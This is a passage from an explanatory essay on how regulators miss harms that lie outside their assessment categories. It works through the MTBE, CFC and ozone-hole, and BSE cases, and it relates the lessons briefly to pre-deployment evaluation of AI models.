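# Institutional ignorance in regulation: how kinds of harm go unrecognised until after deployment, and what this means for governing AI

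## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance in regulation

Institutional ignorance occurs when a regulator or other official decision-maker lacks knowledge relevant to a decision, although that knowledge exists somewhere in society. The term comes from science and technology studies, which examines how societies produce and use scientific knowledge, and it contrasts with societal ignorance, where nobody has the knowledge. Both matter in regulation because, before a product goes on sale, its maker or a public agency usually assesses it only for certain categories of harm, such as acute poisoning. A harm outside those categories can go unrecognised until the product is in wide use, as has happened with chemicals, food, medicines and aircraft. Governments now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI), because developers test new models for some kinds of harm, such as help with cyberattacks,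 but may have no test for others.

### Three conditions of knowledge

The most useful definitions here come from a project of the European Environment Agency (EEA), the European Union body that supplies environmental information to policymakers. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) collected fourteen histories of hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and X-rays, starting with the first reports of radiation injury in 1896. They asked the specialists who wrote the histories when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what later decision-makers should learn.

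The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws the project's answers together and begins by distinguishing risk, uncertainty and ignorance, which policy discussions ordinarily group together as "uncertainty". Under risk, in the strict sense, the assessor knows all the possible outcomes and can give each a sound probability. An insurer pricing ordinary motor cover works in something close to this condition. Under uncertainty, the assessor knows the possible outcomes but lacks adequate data or theory to estimate their probabilities, often because the activity is new or its setting varies too much. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. Before 1974, for example, nobody had suggested that the refrigerants called CFCs could damage the ozone layer, so assessors had no such outcome to assign a probability to.

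Risk assessment is valid only under risk. Safety factors and scenario analysis give some help under uncertainty, though the editors thought it limited. None of these methods can account for an outcome that nobody has thought of.

Ignorance is institutional when information relevant to a decision exists in society but is not available to the people deciding, and societal when nobody in society has it. The editors found institutional ignorance in most of their cases. They proposed that better communication and what they called social learning can cure it, since somebody already has the information. For societal ignorance, which is harder to remedy, they proposed scientific research, along with diversity and flexibility in the technologies a society adopts, so that a surprise from one technology does less damage and people have alternatives.

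The twelve lessons divide roughly along the same line. Seven of them are largely about bringing existing knowledge to the decision:

- look for blind spots within scientific disciplines;
- remove the obstacles between disciplines;
- check assumptions against real conditions of use;
- draw on the knowledge of workers, users and neighbours;
- take account of the values of different social groups;
- keep regulators independent of interested parties;
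- remove institutional obstacles to learning.

Two others, long-term monitoring and the comparison of a product with its alternatives, offer some protection against harms that nobody yet knows about. The remaining three are more general: acknowledging ignorance as well as risk, examining claimed benefits as closely as claimed dangers, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for analysis to finish.

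The project has an obvious selection bias because it covers hazards that had turned out to be serious. Its histories therefore don't show how often early warnings prove false. They are better evidence of how knowledge fails to reach regulators than of how readily regulators should believe a new warning.

### MTBE: an additive approved by the wrong specialists

MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) is a petrol additive that refiners adopted to prevent engine knock when governments began to phase out lead. In the United States, a new additive needed a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the legal test was only whether the fuel would cause emission controls such as catalytic converters to fail. *MTBE: A Precautionary Tale* (McGarity, 2004) reconstructs the EPA's decision. In December 1978 the agency rejected one company's request because it contained too little information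 about catalysts. In February 1979 it approved a petition from the oil company ARCO for blends of up to 7% MTBE, having found that the additive would not worsen vehicle emissions or damage the control devices. The agency did not consider groundwater and had no legal reason to, because any fuel that passed the test was entitled to a waiver.

Petrol, however, sits in tanks under filling stations, and many of the tanks leaked. MTBE dissolves easily in water, travels about as fast as groundwater and breaks down very slowly there. Some people can taste or smell it at a few parts per billion, so a small leak can spoil a large supply. Risk analysts call the chain of steps by which a product leads to a harm a causal pathway, and somebody knew about almost every step in this one. In 1973 Exxon described leaks at service stations as a growing concern. An ARCO engineer later testified that a chemical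 engineer would know that ethers, the chemical family that includes MTBE, are soluble and can contaminate water. The finding that ethers as a group break down slowly goes back to a paper of 1954 and a textbook of 1960, according to *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead* (Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, 2001).

Use of MTBE rose steeply after 1990, when Congress required cleaner-burning petrol in the most polluted cities. In 1995, Santa Monica, California, found the chemical in its drinking-water wells. The city lost 71% of its local supply and had to buy about half its water from outside, at $3.5 million a year. California ordered a phase-out in 1999.

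The EEA's editors treat the approval of MTBE as a clear case of institutional ignorance, because specialists in engines, combustion and air pollution dominated the decision and disregarded the effects on water, although the information was available. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, who wrote the case study, are more cautious. They found no document from the time MTBE came into use in which anyone predicted its persistence, and the first experimental warnings about MTBE itself date from 1990. In 1979 there was only general knowledge of ethers, which a competent chemist could have applied.

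So "available in society" is a matter of degree, and hindsight makes knowledge look more available than it was. In a large enough library, an investigator can nearly always find an old paper that somebody should have read. A fairer test is whether a specialist from the missing field, shown the product and its intended use, would have raised the problem without doing new research. A groundwater chemist probably would have done so for MTBE on learning that the petrol industry proposed to store large volumes of a soluble ether underground.

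### Why a missing harm counts as zero

A conventional risk assessment multiplies the probability of each harm by the damage it would do, and adds up the results:

R = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here R is the expected damage, p the probability of a harm and d its size, and the sum runs over the n harms on the assessor's list. A harm that is not on the list adds nothing to the total, however large it is, just as if the assessor had studied it and found it impossible.

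Take a fuel additive that brings benefits worth $100 million. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Harm | Probability | Damage if it occurs | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness from exhaust fumes | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |
| Failure of catalytic converters | 5% | $100 million | $5 million |
| Poisoning of refinery workers | 1% | $500 million | $5 million |
| **Total of the listed harms** | | | **$30 million** |
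| Contaminated groundwater (not on the list) | 20% | $2,000 million | $400 million |
| **Total with groundwater** | | | **$430 million** |

The additive's benefits exceed the expected damage from the harms on the current list by $70 million, so the regulator approves it. If the list included damage to groundwater, the additive would cost society $330 million more than it brings in.

The usual precautions do not correct the error, because they adjust only the harms already listed. Suppose a cautious official triples every figure in the last column. The listed harms now total $90 million, still below the benefit, and the official approves with more confidence. Better data on exhaust fumes might change the first line by a few million dollars, but it would not add the missing entry either. The official total would remain $30 million even if the groundwater damage were ten times as large, at $20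 billion.

Hidden harms also distort comparisons between products. If refiners could get the same benefit by changing how they process crude oil, with expected damage of $50 million and no hidden harms, the assessment would wrongly rank this option below the additive. Such mistakes are likely to favour new products, because people have had decades to discover and list the harms of old ones. By the 1970s, people had listed many harms from lead but hardly any from MTBE.

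An assessor could add a line for "other harms", but under ignorance would have no sound way to fill it in. The assessor can still sometimes judge how bad an unforeseen harm would be. A substance that persists and spreads will keep having its effects, whatever they are, for years after a ban, and the EEA's editors suggest treating persistence and spread as warnings in themselves.

### From Collingridge to Stirling and Gross

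In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar of technology policy David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this timing problem, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology, a society can change it cheaply but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but factories, habits and other technologies have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. MTBE passed from the first stage to the second within about twenty years. By 2000, according to McGarity, more than 30% of petrol sold in the United States was reformulated to burn more cleanly, and about 87% of that contained MTBE. Collingridge recommended favouring technologies whose mistakes can be detected quickly and corrected cheaply, and did not expect forecasting to solve the dilemma.

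In anticipatory regulation, regulators try to identify and limit harms before they occur, or while the technology is still changing. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to users, is one example. Both take place at the early stage in Collingridge's scheme, when the fewest harms are likely to be known.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, wrote about the quality of knowledge rather than about time, as Collingridge had. *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) distinguishes risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. Wynne later summarised these categories in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019), describing ignorance as a state in which scientists do not even know the right questions to ask. Wynne uses indeterminacy partly to mean that experts forget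 the conditions under which they established a piece of knowledge and then apply it where those conditions do not hold.

Wynne had watched this happen to sheep farmers in Cumbria, a hill region in the north of England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto British uplands. Government scientists at first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. The forecast used to set the length of the ban was reasonable given its assumptions. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days, and that samples of Cumbrian lamb had shown 1,500 becquerels per kilogram against a limit of 1,000. At that rate, a lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram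 would have about 450 after 21 days, provided it ate no more caesium.

The lambs did eat more caesium. Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), explains that the scientists had based their model on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically and keep it out of plants. Hill soils are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again. In July the government made the ban indefinite. According to the Food Standards Agency, restrictions across the United Kingdom covered about 9,800 holdings with more than four million sheep, and the last of them ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

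The soil error may not have been institutional ignorance. Wynne says scientists had studied erosion in upland peat and how deep substances sink into it, but not chemical mobility, so perhaps nobody knew the answer. A smaller episode from the aftermath of the same summer is a much clearer case. Scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, on the hills would bind the caesium, so they fenced sheep into treated and untreated plots to compare them. Farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming open fells and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. The farmers had offered their knowledge directly to the people in charge, but it had no effect because the scientists did not count farmers as a source of expertise.

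Wynne's evidence comes mainly from interviews in one close-knit community, although Nisbet, of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, gives much the same account of the soil model and of the neglect of farmers' knowledge. Local people and workers can also be wrong. The EEA's editors cite asbestos workers who took the healthy pensioners at the company Christmas party as proof that asbestos was harmless, forgetting the colleagues who had died. Farmers and workers are worth asking because they see different things from the experts, but their statements need checking like anyone else's.

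Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, developed Wynne's scheme from the late 1990s, and both were editors of the EEA volume. Stirling's matrix classifies incomplete knowledge by how well we know the probabilities and how well we know the possible outcomes. If we know both well, the condition is risk. If only the probabilities are in doubt, it is uncertainty, and if both are in doubt, it is ignorance. Stirling used the term ambiguity for the fourth condition, in which only the outcomes are in doubt. People may then agree on what is likely to happen but disagree about which effects matter or how to describe them. One person may judge a genetically modified crop by its safety as food, and another by its effect on farmers' control over their seed. Stirling criticised institutions for treating all these kinds of problem as risk, because that is the condition in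 which their methods give a single answer.

In *Ignorance and Surprise* (2010), the German sociologist Matthias Gross distinguishes non-knowledge from nescience. Non-knowledge is a gap specific enough that people can name it and plan around it. Nescience, which is closest to what the EEA calls ignorance, is a complete absence of knowledge that people recognise only after a surprise. Gross studied ecological restoration projects in Chicago and near Leipzig, where managers went ahead expecting surprises and used each one to decide what to do next.

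A serious objection to all this work is that anyone can appeal to unknown harms against any product. Wynne records a public meeting in London in 2001 at which a government commission asked the chair of Britain's advisory committee on genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns. The chair asked which unknowns, and said that scientists had to be specific. Wynne presents the reply as a failure to understand the question. But the reply has some force, since a regulator cannot refuse a licence on a ground that applies equally to every applicant. Wynne's better answer is that ignorance varies. Nobody can measure it, but surprises are more likely when a company hurries an immature science into commercial use, and a regulator can see in advance whether this is happening.

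### Innocent and motivated ignorance

The regulators in the examples so far would have been glad to know more, or at least had nothing obvious to gain from not knowing. The later history of MTBE is different. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, approved toxicity tests on the additive, all for inhalation. Its own MTBE working group suggested tests in drinking water, but the industry repeatedly rejected the idea. A 1985 report by the institute mentioned accidental spills but left out the large body of information that companies held on leaking tanks. The following year a contractor for a federal committee relied on that report for its account of accidental releases and listed leaking tanks as a minor source. ARCO assured the committee that losses from tanks would be extremely small.

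McGarity bases this part of the account largely on documents disclosed in litigation and acknowledges a law firm's help in gathering information, so the selection may be biased against the companies. One explanation McGarity considers is that the law itself rewards firms for remaining ignorant. A company that commissions a test may lose its market because of the result, while a company that doesn't can truthfully say it has no evidence of harm.

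In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), the sociologist Linsey McGoey argues that not knowing can help an organisation deny liability after a disaster, and sometimes keep its authority. McGoey calls this strategic ignorance and uses it to dispute the common view that ignorance is always a weakness. The main example is the antibiotic Ketek, whose manufacturer and regulator each had reasons to show how little they had known about problems with its safety data.

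Steve Rayner, an anthropologist at Oxford, offered an explanation that depends less on calculation. Every organisation works with a simplified picture of the world, Rayner argued in *Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2012), and some information threatens the picture so badly that the organisation has to keep it out. Rayner described four ways of doing so:

- Denial is a refusal to acknowledge the information at all.
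- Dismissal admits that the information exists but rejects it as wrong or irrelevant, as when ARCO told the committee that tank losses would be tiny.
- Diversion sets up some other activity that draws attention away. The inhalation tests had something of this character, since the industry group hoped they would make a government order for further testing unnecessary.
- Displacement means managing a substitute for the problem, such as a computer model, in place of the problem itself. The caesium scientists came close to it when they held to their forecast through the summer of 1986 while the readings from the sheep contradicted it.

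None of the four requires anyone to lie, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell motivated ignorance from the innocent kind. The most useful sign is how an institution responds when somebody brings it the missing information. The remedy depends on that response, because better communication helps only an institution that is willing to listen. In 1979, a groundwater chemist with a seat at the meeting and a legal right to be heard might have changed the decision on MTBE. By December 1986, the EPA's own staff were raising groundwater contamination at a public meeting, where the project manager told the companies that more than 700,000 underground tanks held petroleum products and about 30% of them leaked. After more than a year of negotiation, the EPA still settled for a testing agreement under which the companies did no environmental tests and very little work on the effects of swallowing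 MTBE.

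## CFCs and the ozone hole

MTBE polluted wells even though chemists, tank owners and oil companies each knew part of the causal pathway. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers sold from the 1930s as refrigerants and later as spray-can propellants. For about four decades, no one knew how they could damage the ozone layer, which makes them the clearest example of societal ignorance among the cases considered here. That ignorance ended in June 1974, when two chemists published a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone. Most governments then did little for another decade, for reasons other than ignorance of the mechanism.

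### Why CFCs passed the safety tests

The refrigerants of the 1920s were dangerous in homes. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide are corrosive and toxic, and ethylene is flammable. The developers of dichlorodifluoromethane (CFC-12) wanted a gas without these faults. In *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, a report for the US Bureau of Mines, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) explain that health and explosion hazards therefore received "primary attention". They add that CFC-12 was chosen for commercial use on the basis of their toxicity tests and a preliminary study in another laboratory.

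Underwriters' Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, ran similar experiments. It put groups of twelve guinea pigs in chambers with different concentrations of a refrigerant, removed three at a time after five minutes, half an hour, one hour and two hours, and examined the survivors over the next two to ten days. This was a sensible way to test the danger of a kitchen leak, where a householder, repairman or firefighter might breathe a lot of gas for a short time. CFC-12 did well in the tests, and the results were correct. In 1930 its inventor, Thomas Midgley, inhaled some in front of the American Chemical Society and put out a candle by exhaling it onto the flame.

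CFC-12 is safe to breathe and does not burn because it reacts with almost nothing at ground level, which also means that nothing there removes it. It hardly dissolves in rain or seawater, and no known organism breaks it down, so it mixes through the lower atmosphere and over years drifts up into the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 kilometres up and holds most of the world's ozone. A more reactive gas would have broken down on the way, but the developers had selected for safety indoors and so ended up with a molecule durable enough to reach the stratosphere.

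### The mechanism of 1974

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, throughout the lower atmosphere. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that its presence was "no conceivable hazard", a sentence that Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* says Lovelock later found to be completely wrong. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard of the measurements in 1972 and wondered what finally happens to a molecule that reacts with so little. Mario Molina joined Rowland's group the following year, and they looked for anything that might remove CFCs. Rain, oceans, living things and reactions in the lower air were all too slow. That left ultraviolet light at 20 to 40 kilometres, which is strong enough to break the molecule:

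CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, which does not block the ultraviolet light that ozone does. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a little chlorine destroys a lot of ozone. The cycle stops when chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can later release the chlorine.

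Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. At 1972 production rates, their concentrations would eventually rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Concentrations would fall only slowly after production stopped. If the gases decay exponentially with those lifetimes, 29% to 72% of the stock would remain fifty years after the last release.

Some people had come close to this finding before 1974. *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons* (Bryce, 1971), an internal memo at the chemical company 3M, discusses a colleague's worry that fluorocarbons have "no natural sink". Bryce expected CFCs to lose their chlorine under ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere, but thought that the chlorine would end up as hydrogen chloride and that ozone would attack the rest of the molecule. Atmospheric chemists had worked out by 1971 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone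 in a similar cycle, and by 1973 others were studying chlorine. So for the last two or three years before 1974, the necessary knowledge existed but was spread among people who mostly did not know of one another. In 1930, no specialist shown a refrigerator could have raised the problem without years of new research, because that knowledge did not yet exist.

### A known harm and a falling estimate

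After 1974, ozone loss was recognised as a possible harm and the dispute was about its size, so ignorance had become uncertainty, in the terms of the previous section.

An American federal task force reviewed the evidence within a year. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Schulz, 1975) describes its proposal that the government end uses that release CFC-11 and CFC-12 unless somebody disproved a major part of the theory within two and a half years. The proposal was conditional on a National Academy of Sciences study agreeing with the task force's assessment. The task force argued that because the damage would follow the releases by decades, officials should treat a well-supported prediction as though the harm were already happening. The chemical industry answered that fluorocarbons were innocent until proven guilty. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased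 out CFCs in spray cans, but most of the world did not, and other uses grew. DuPont, the largest producer, later acknowledged in a position statement that world production had returned to its mid-1970s level.

Governments had some scientific excuse for waiting. In 1976 an Academy panel put the eventual loss of ozone at 7.5%. Its successor raised the figure to 16.5%, as Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, while a British government report called such estimates of doubtful significance. The Academy then lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. An official who read only the last two reports could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The industry's research programme took a similar view in a summary dated 1 June 1985. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) calls the theory a serious concern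 but says there was time to test it without significant risk to the population.

The European Environment Agency's editors call this period regulatory neglect. That description seems fair for the governments that did nothing in the 1970s, but less fair for an official in 1984, whose best scientific advice was wrongly reassuring. The models behind all the estimates left out the same reactions, so revising the estimates could not reveal the error.

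### The loss over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone at its Halley station in 1957. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure. October readings at Halley were around 300 units in the early years, but fell below 200 for the first time in 1983. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the decline in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues estimated in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986) that October ozone in the early 1980s was about 30% below its earlier level.

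Scientists had expected a global loss of about 1% a decade, starting near 40 kilometres, where ozone varies little naturally and a trend would be easiest to see. The Academy had therefore advised researchers to look for changes in the upper stratosphere. Farman and colleagues point out that the models behind such forecasts described a single latitude, 30° north, and that people often assumed by default that the results were global. Farman's team also found that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, which suggested a chemical cause, and proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic unusually sensitive to chlorine.

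Solomon and colleagues proposed the missing reactions the following year. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally locked up in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the polar winter the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and on the surface of the cloud particles the two compounds react:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise bind the chlorine in inactive compounds again. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules into atoms, which destroy about 0.6% of the ozone a day through September. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so most of the loss occurs through a variant of the 1974 cycle in which chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other. Aircraft measurements in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was responsible,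 rather than rising air or the solar cycle, as rival theories had proposed.

This was less of a surprise than the 1974 mechanism had been, because Molina and Rowland had written that essentially nothing was known about reactions of chlorine on particles in the stratosphere. Gross calls this kind of known gap non-knowledge. Chemists had also met the reaction in the laboratory. Block and colleagues list a University of Illinois project in which researchers tested it on walls coated with sulphuric acid and found it too slow to matter. They also list a 1984 project on the same compounds as gases. Solid surfaces seemed to speed the reactions up strongly, and the researchers wanted a clean measurement of the gases, so they planned to use large chambers to minimise "interference" from the walls. But the surface effect they were trying to exclude was close to the process that was then destroying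 ozone over Antarctica.

### What happened to the satellite data

The American satellite Nimbus-7 had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. According to the European Environment Agency, it had detected major depletion before the British announcement, but the results were "considered suspect and set aside". Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives a common classroom version that goes further, in which NASA scientists had told their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to look.

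Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two of the NASA scientists involved, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. They write that the software compared the satellite's readings with 21 standard ozone profiles, ranging from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It flagged readings below 180 units, which were too far outside that range to process reliably, but did not delete them. Processing was running about nine months late, so the data for October 1983 came up only in June 1984. The staff noticed the jump in flags within hours. They suspected a fault and compared the readings with those from the South Pole station, which showed a normal value of about 300 units.

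The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Halley did not send its data to the international archive, so the team had nothing else to check the satellite readings against until October 1984, when new South Pole readings arrived and matched them. In December the team submitted a conference abstract on the low values, five months before the British paper came out.

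Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own work. McPeters had told much the same story in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. He blamed the legend on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. But the abstract is better evidence than anyone's memory, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), who went through the record in *What did NASA know?*, accepts the NASA account. The EEA's version also comes from a participant, Joe Farman, who wrote the halocarbons chapter in its volume. In an interview for the British Library, Farman complained that the software had flagged something like 70% of one October's data while nobody was checking, but he also said that NASA knew of the losses before May 1985.

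The EEA is therefore right that scientists suspected the data, but they did not drop the matter, as "set aside" might suggest. Its broader point about assumptions partly holds, because a range based on past observations made a real change look like an instrument fault. But Schmidt attributes the delay mainly to poor communication between isolated groups, and one letter strongly supports this. On 10 October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British authors, wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley. Wallops, which worked with balloons and rockets, replied that a colleague there would get the letter, and no record shows that it ever reached the satellite team in Maryland. Japanese scientists had also recorded low values at their Syowa station in 1982, but few people noticed when they reported them in 1984.

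This case of societal ignorance therefore included a small episode of institutional ignorance. The episode probably caused a delay of less than a year, because the satellite data that could have been used to answer Shanklin did not exist in usable form before June 1984.

### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to share research on ozone but could not agree on controls. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999. In 1992 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 1996 (Times Higher Education, *A warm weather warning*). Bhartia and McPeters think the ozone hole may not have directly influenced the signing, because plans for a phase-out were already under way, but that it did much to make the public and policymakers accept the cuts. Governments signed before they had proof, in the same month that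 the research aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence. The ozone layer is now recovering, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025).

### Novelty, persistence and spread as warning signs

The EEA's editors also count novelty as a warning sign, alongside persistence and spread, and think all three could have made regulators more careful with CFCs from the start. They say that future surprises will probably be smaller if regulators screen out substances that persist and build up in living things, but they do not claim that the warning signs reveal what the harm will be.

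Novelty alone does little to narrow down which chemicals to scrutinise, because all synthetic organic chemicals were novel. Schulz estimated that about 10,000 were in use in 1975, with more than 500 new ones each year.

Persistence and spread together are more selective criteria. Bryce's memo allows a small test of them because it listed long-lasting fluorocarbons made by 3M and other companies before anyone knew whether they would prove harmful. Bryce thought fluorinated plastics and rubbers would lie unchanged in the ground for thousands of years. A regulator screening for persistence alone would have flagged them, although they have done little harm as finished solids. A regulator who also considered spread could have let them through, leaving three groups, none of which looks like a clear false alarm. CFCs damaged the ozone layer. The chemicals for treating fabrics belong to the family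 now called PFAS, which has contaminated drinking water in many countries. 3M's inert liquids evaporate into powerful greenhouse gases, though production was tiny.

This striking result comes from only one, unusually durable family of chemicals. Calculating a false-alarm rate would mean counting across all 10,000 substances, including the persistent ones that never caused harm.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the regulator does next. A ban on CFCs in 1930 would have left ammonia and sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens. A false alarm that leads only to research wastes some money, and the industry's own research on CFCs gives an idea of how much. In July 1972 DuPont invited other producers to a seminar on the ecology of fluorocarbons. It had no evidence of harm, but nearly a billion pounds of the gases entered the air each year, and it reasoned that they must either be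 building up or coming down somewhere. Fifteen companies attended and set up a joint programme, which by mid-1985 had committed $16.9 million to projects, or about $1.3 million a year. If 200 chemicals (an invented figure) had shown the warning signs and each had needed as much research, the total would have been $260 million a year, or roughly $4 for every ton of synthetic organic chemicals that the world produced in 1970.

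The money might still have funded research on the wrong question. In its invitation, DuPont referred to effects on plants and animals, while Molina and Rowland, working on a government grant, found the mechanism. They found it quickly, submitting their paper in January 1974, because they asked where CFCs finally break down and what they turn into. A regulator can ask the maker of any persistent product the same questions without having a particular harm in mind.

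It would not have revealed the hole itself, which depended on cloud chemistry that nobody had worked out. Finding the hole required somebody to measure ozone in Antarctica year after year, with no particular reason to expect a change. The European Environment Agency finds it hardly reassuring that the discovery came from general research done for another purpose. Farman, who had run the measurements, said in the British Library interview that nobody had really thought of Antarctica as the place to look.

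## Mad cow disease: knowledge that did not reach the regulator

No one could have warned refrigerator makers about ozone in 1930, but British government vets saw a possible danger to people from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, as soon as they identified it in cattle in 1986. The government nevertheless kept assuring the public until March 1996 that beef was safe.

BSE destroys the brain and is always fatal. It belongs to a family of untreatable diseases that includes scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) reports that the British epidemic infected 170,000 cattle and led the government to kill 4.4 million as a precaution. It gives 164 British deaths from variant CJD, the human form of BSE, but Britain's CJD surveillance unit now puts the figure at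 178.

### The scrapie theory

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. Cattle feed often contained meat and bone meal, which rendering plants made from slaughterhouse waste. Ministry scientists soon confirmed that contaminated feed was spreading the disease, and they suspected that it had started as scrapie, which is endemic in British sheep. There was no evidence that anyone had ever caught CJD from eating mutton, so if BSE was scrapie in a new host, beef was probably safe too.

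*'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's case study for the European Environment Agency's collection, explains two weak points in this reasoning. Nobody knew whether BSE came from scrapie, and its origin is still unclear. Even if it did, researchers had reported by 1987 that they could not predict which other species a strain of scrapie would infect once it had jumped to a new one. Nobody knew which parts of a cow were free of infection or how much a person would have to eat to fall ill, and no test could detect the disease in a live animal before symptoms appeared.

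Officials understood this. In early 1988 the under-secretary responsible for animal health told colleagues that there was no evidence people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". Aldy and Viscusi (2012), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, say that the government and public health officials failed to identify the risk to humans. That describes the government's public statements better than its internal papers. The ministry knew from the beginning which harm was possible and lacked only a probability for it, so it faced uncertainty rather than ignorance.

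### Seventeen months inside one ministry

The agriculture ministry had to both protect the public from food hazards and promote the economic interests of farmers and food companies. In December 1986 it required strict confidentiality from the scientists at its Central Veterinary Laboratory. During the first half of 1987 it restricted information about BSE even within the State Veterinary Service. The chief veterinary officer warned the minister that publicity might produce "hysterical demands" for drastic measures and lead other countries to refuse British cattle. Officials also decided not to make farmers report cases, partly because a reporting requirement might suggest to the public that meat or milk was dangerous.

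The Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor, heard about BSE in March 1988, about 17 months after the agriculture ministry did. Agriculture officials told the Department of Health only because their ministers wanted his support for leaving visibly sick cattle in the human food supply. He insisted on an expert committee instead.

Until then, vets had been assessing what might be a human disease almost without doctors. They did the veterinary work well and traced the feed quickly. But in May 1988, two months after the health department learned of BSE, a meeting at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, which checks medicines such as vaccines, concluded that BSE might be transmissible to humans. It reached this view by analogy with scrapie and CJD, without needing a new experiment. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone know of no earlier official document that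 treats the danger as more than remote. The agriculture ministry also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which tracked new human diseases, out of BSE policy throughout. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales later explained that officials feared its involvement would look like an admission that people were at risk.

Money also affected the ministry's response. By mid-1988 it knew of roughly 1,200 cattle with symptoms, most of which farmers had sold for human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensating farmers for destroying these animals would have cost about £1.5 million, whereas slaughtering almost the entire national herd might have cost £12–15 billion. In February 1988 officials had recommended the cheaper policy of destroying only cattle with symptoms and compensating their owners. The minister, John MacGregor, rejected it, asking where the offsetting savings would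 come from and predicting that the policy would make the export position worse.

A rough calculation suggests how low the risk had to be for this refusal to make sense even financially. In 1998 the government expected BSE to cost its agriculture departments £4.2 billion between 1996 and 2001. Suppose that removing sick cattle early would have avoided only 1% of that, or £42 million (the 1% is invented). Spending the £1.5 million would then have been worthwhile if the chance that BSE could infect people was above 1.5/42, or about 3.6%, without counting deaths. Officials thought the chance was slight, but they had no data that could distinguish 1% from 10%.

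### What the Southwood committee left out

The zoologist Sir Richard Southwood chaired the four-member expert committee, which included a neurologist and a virologist. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, it insisted that sick cattle should no longer go into food and that farmers should receive compensation. The same day, the ministry announced a ban on feeding cattle and sheep protein to cattle and sheep. Southwood recalls in *'Too secret...too late'* (1998) that the ban was initially for only six months and that the committee had to press the ministry to make it indefinite.

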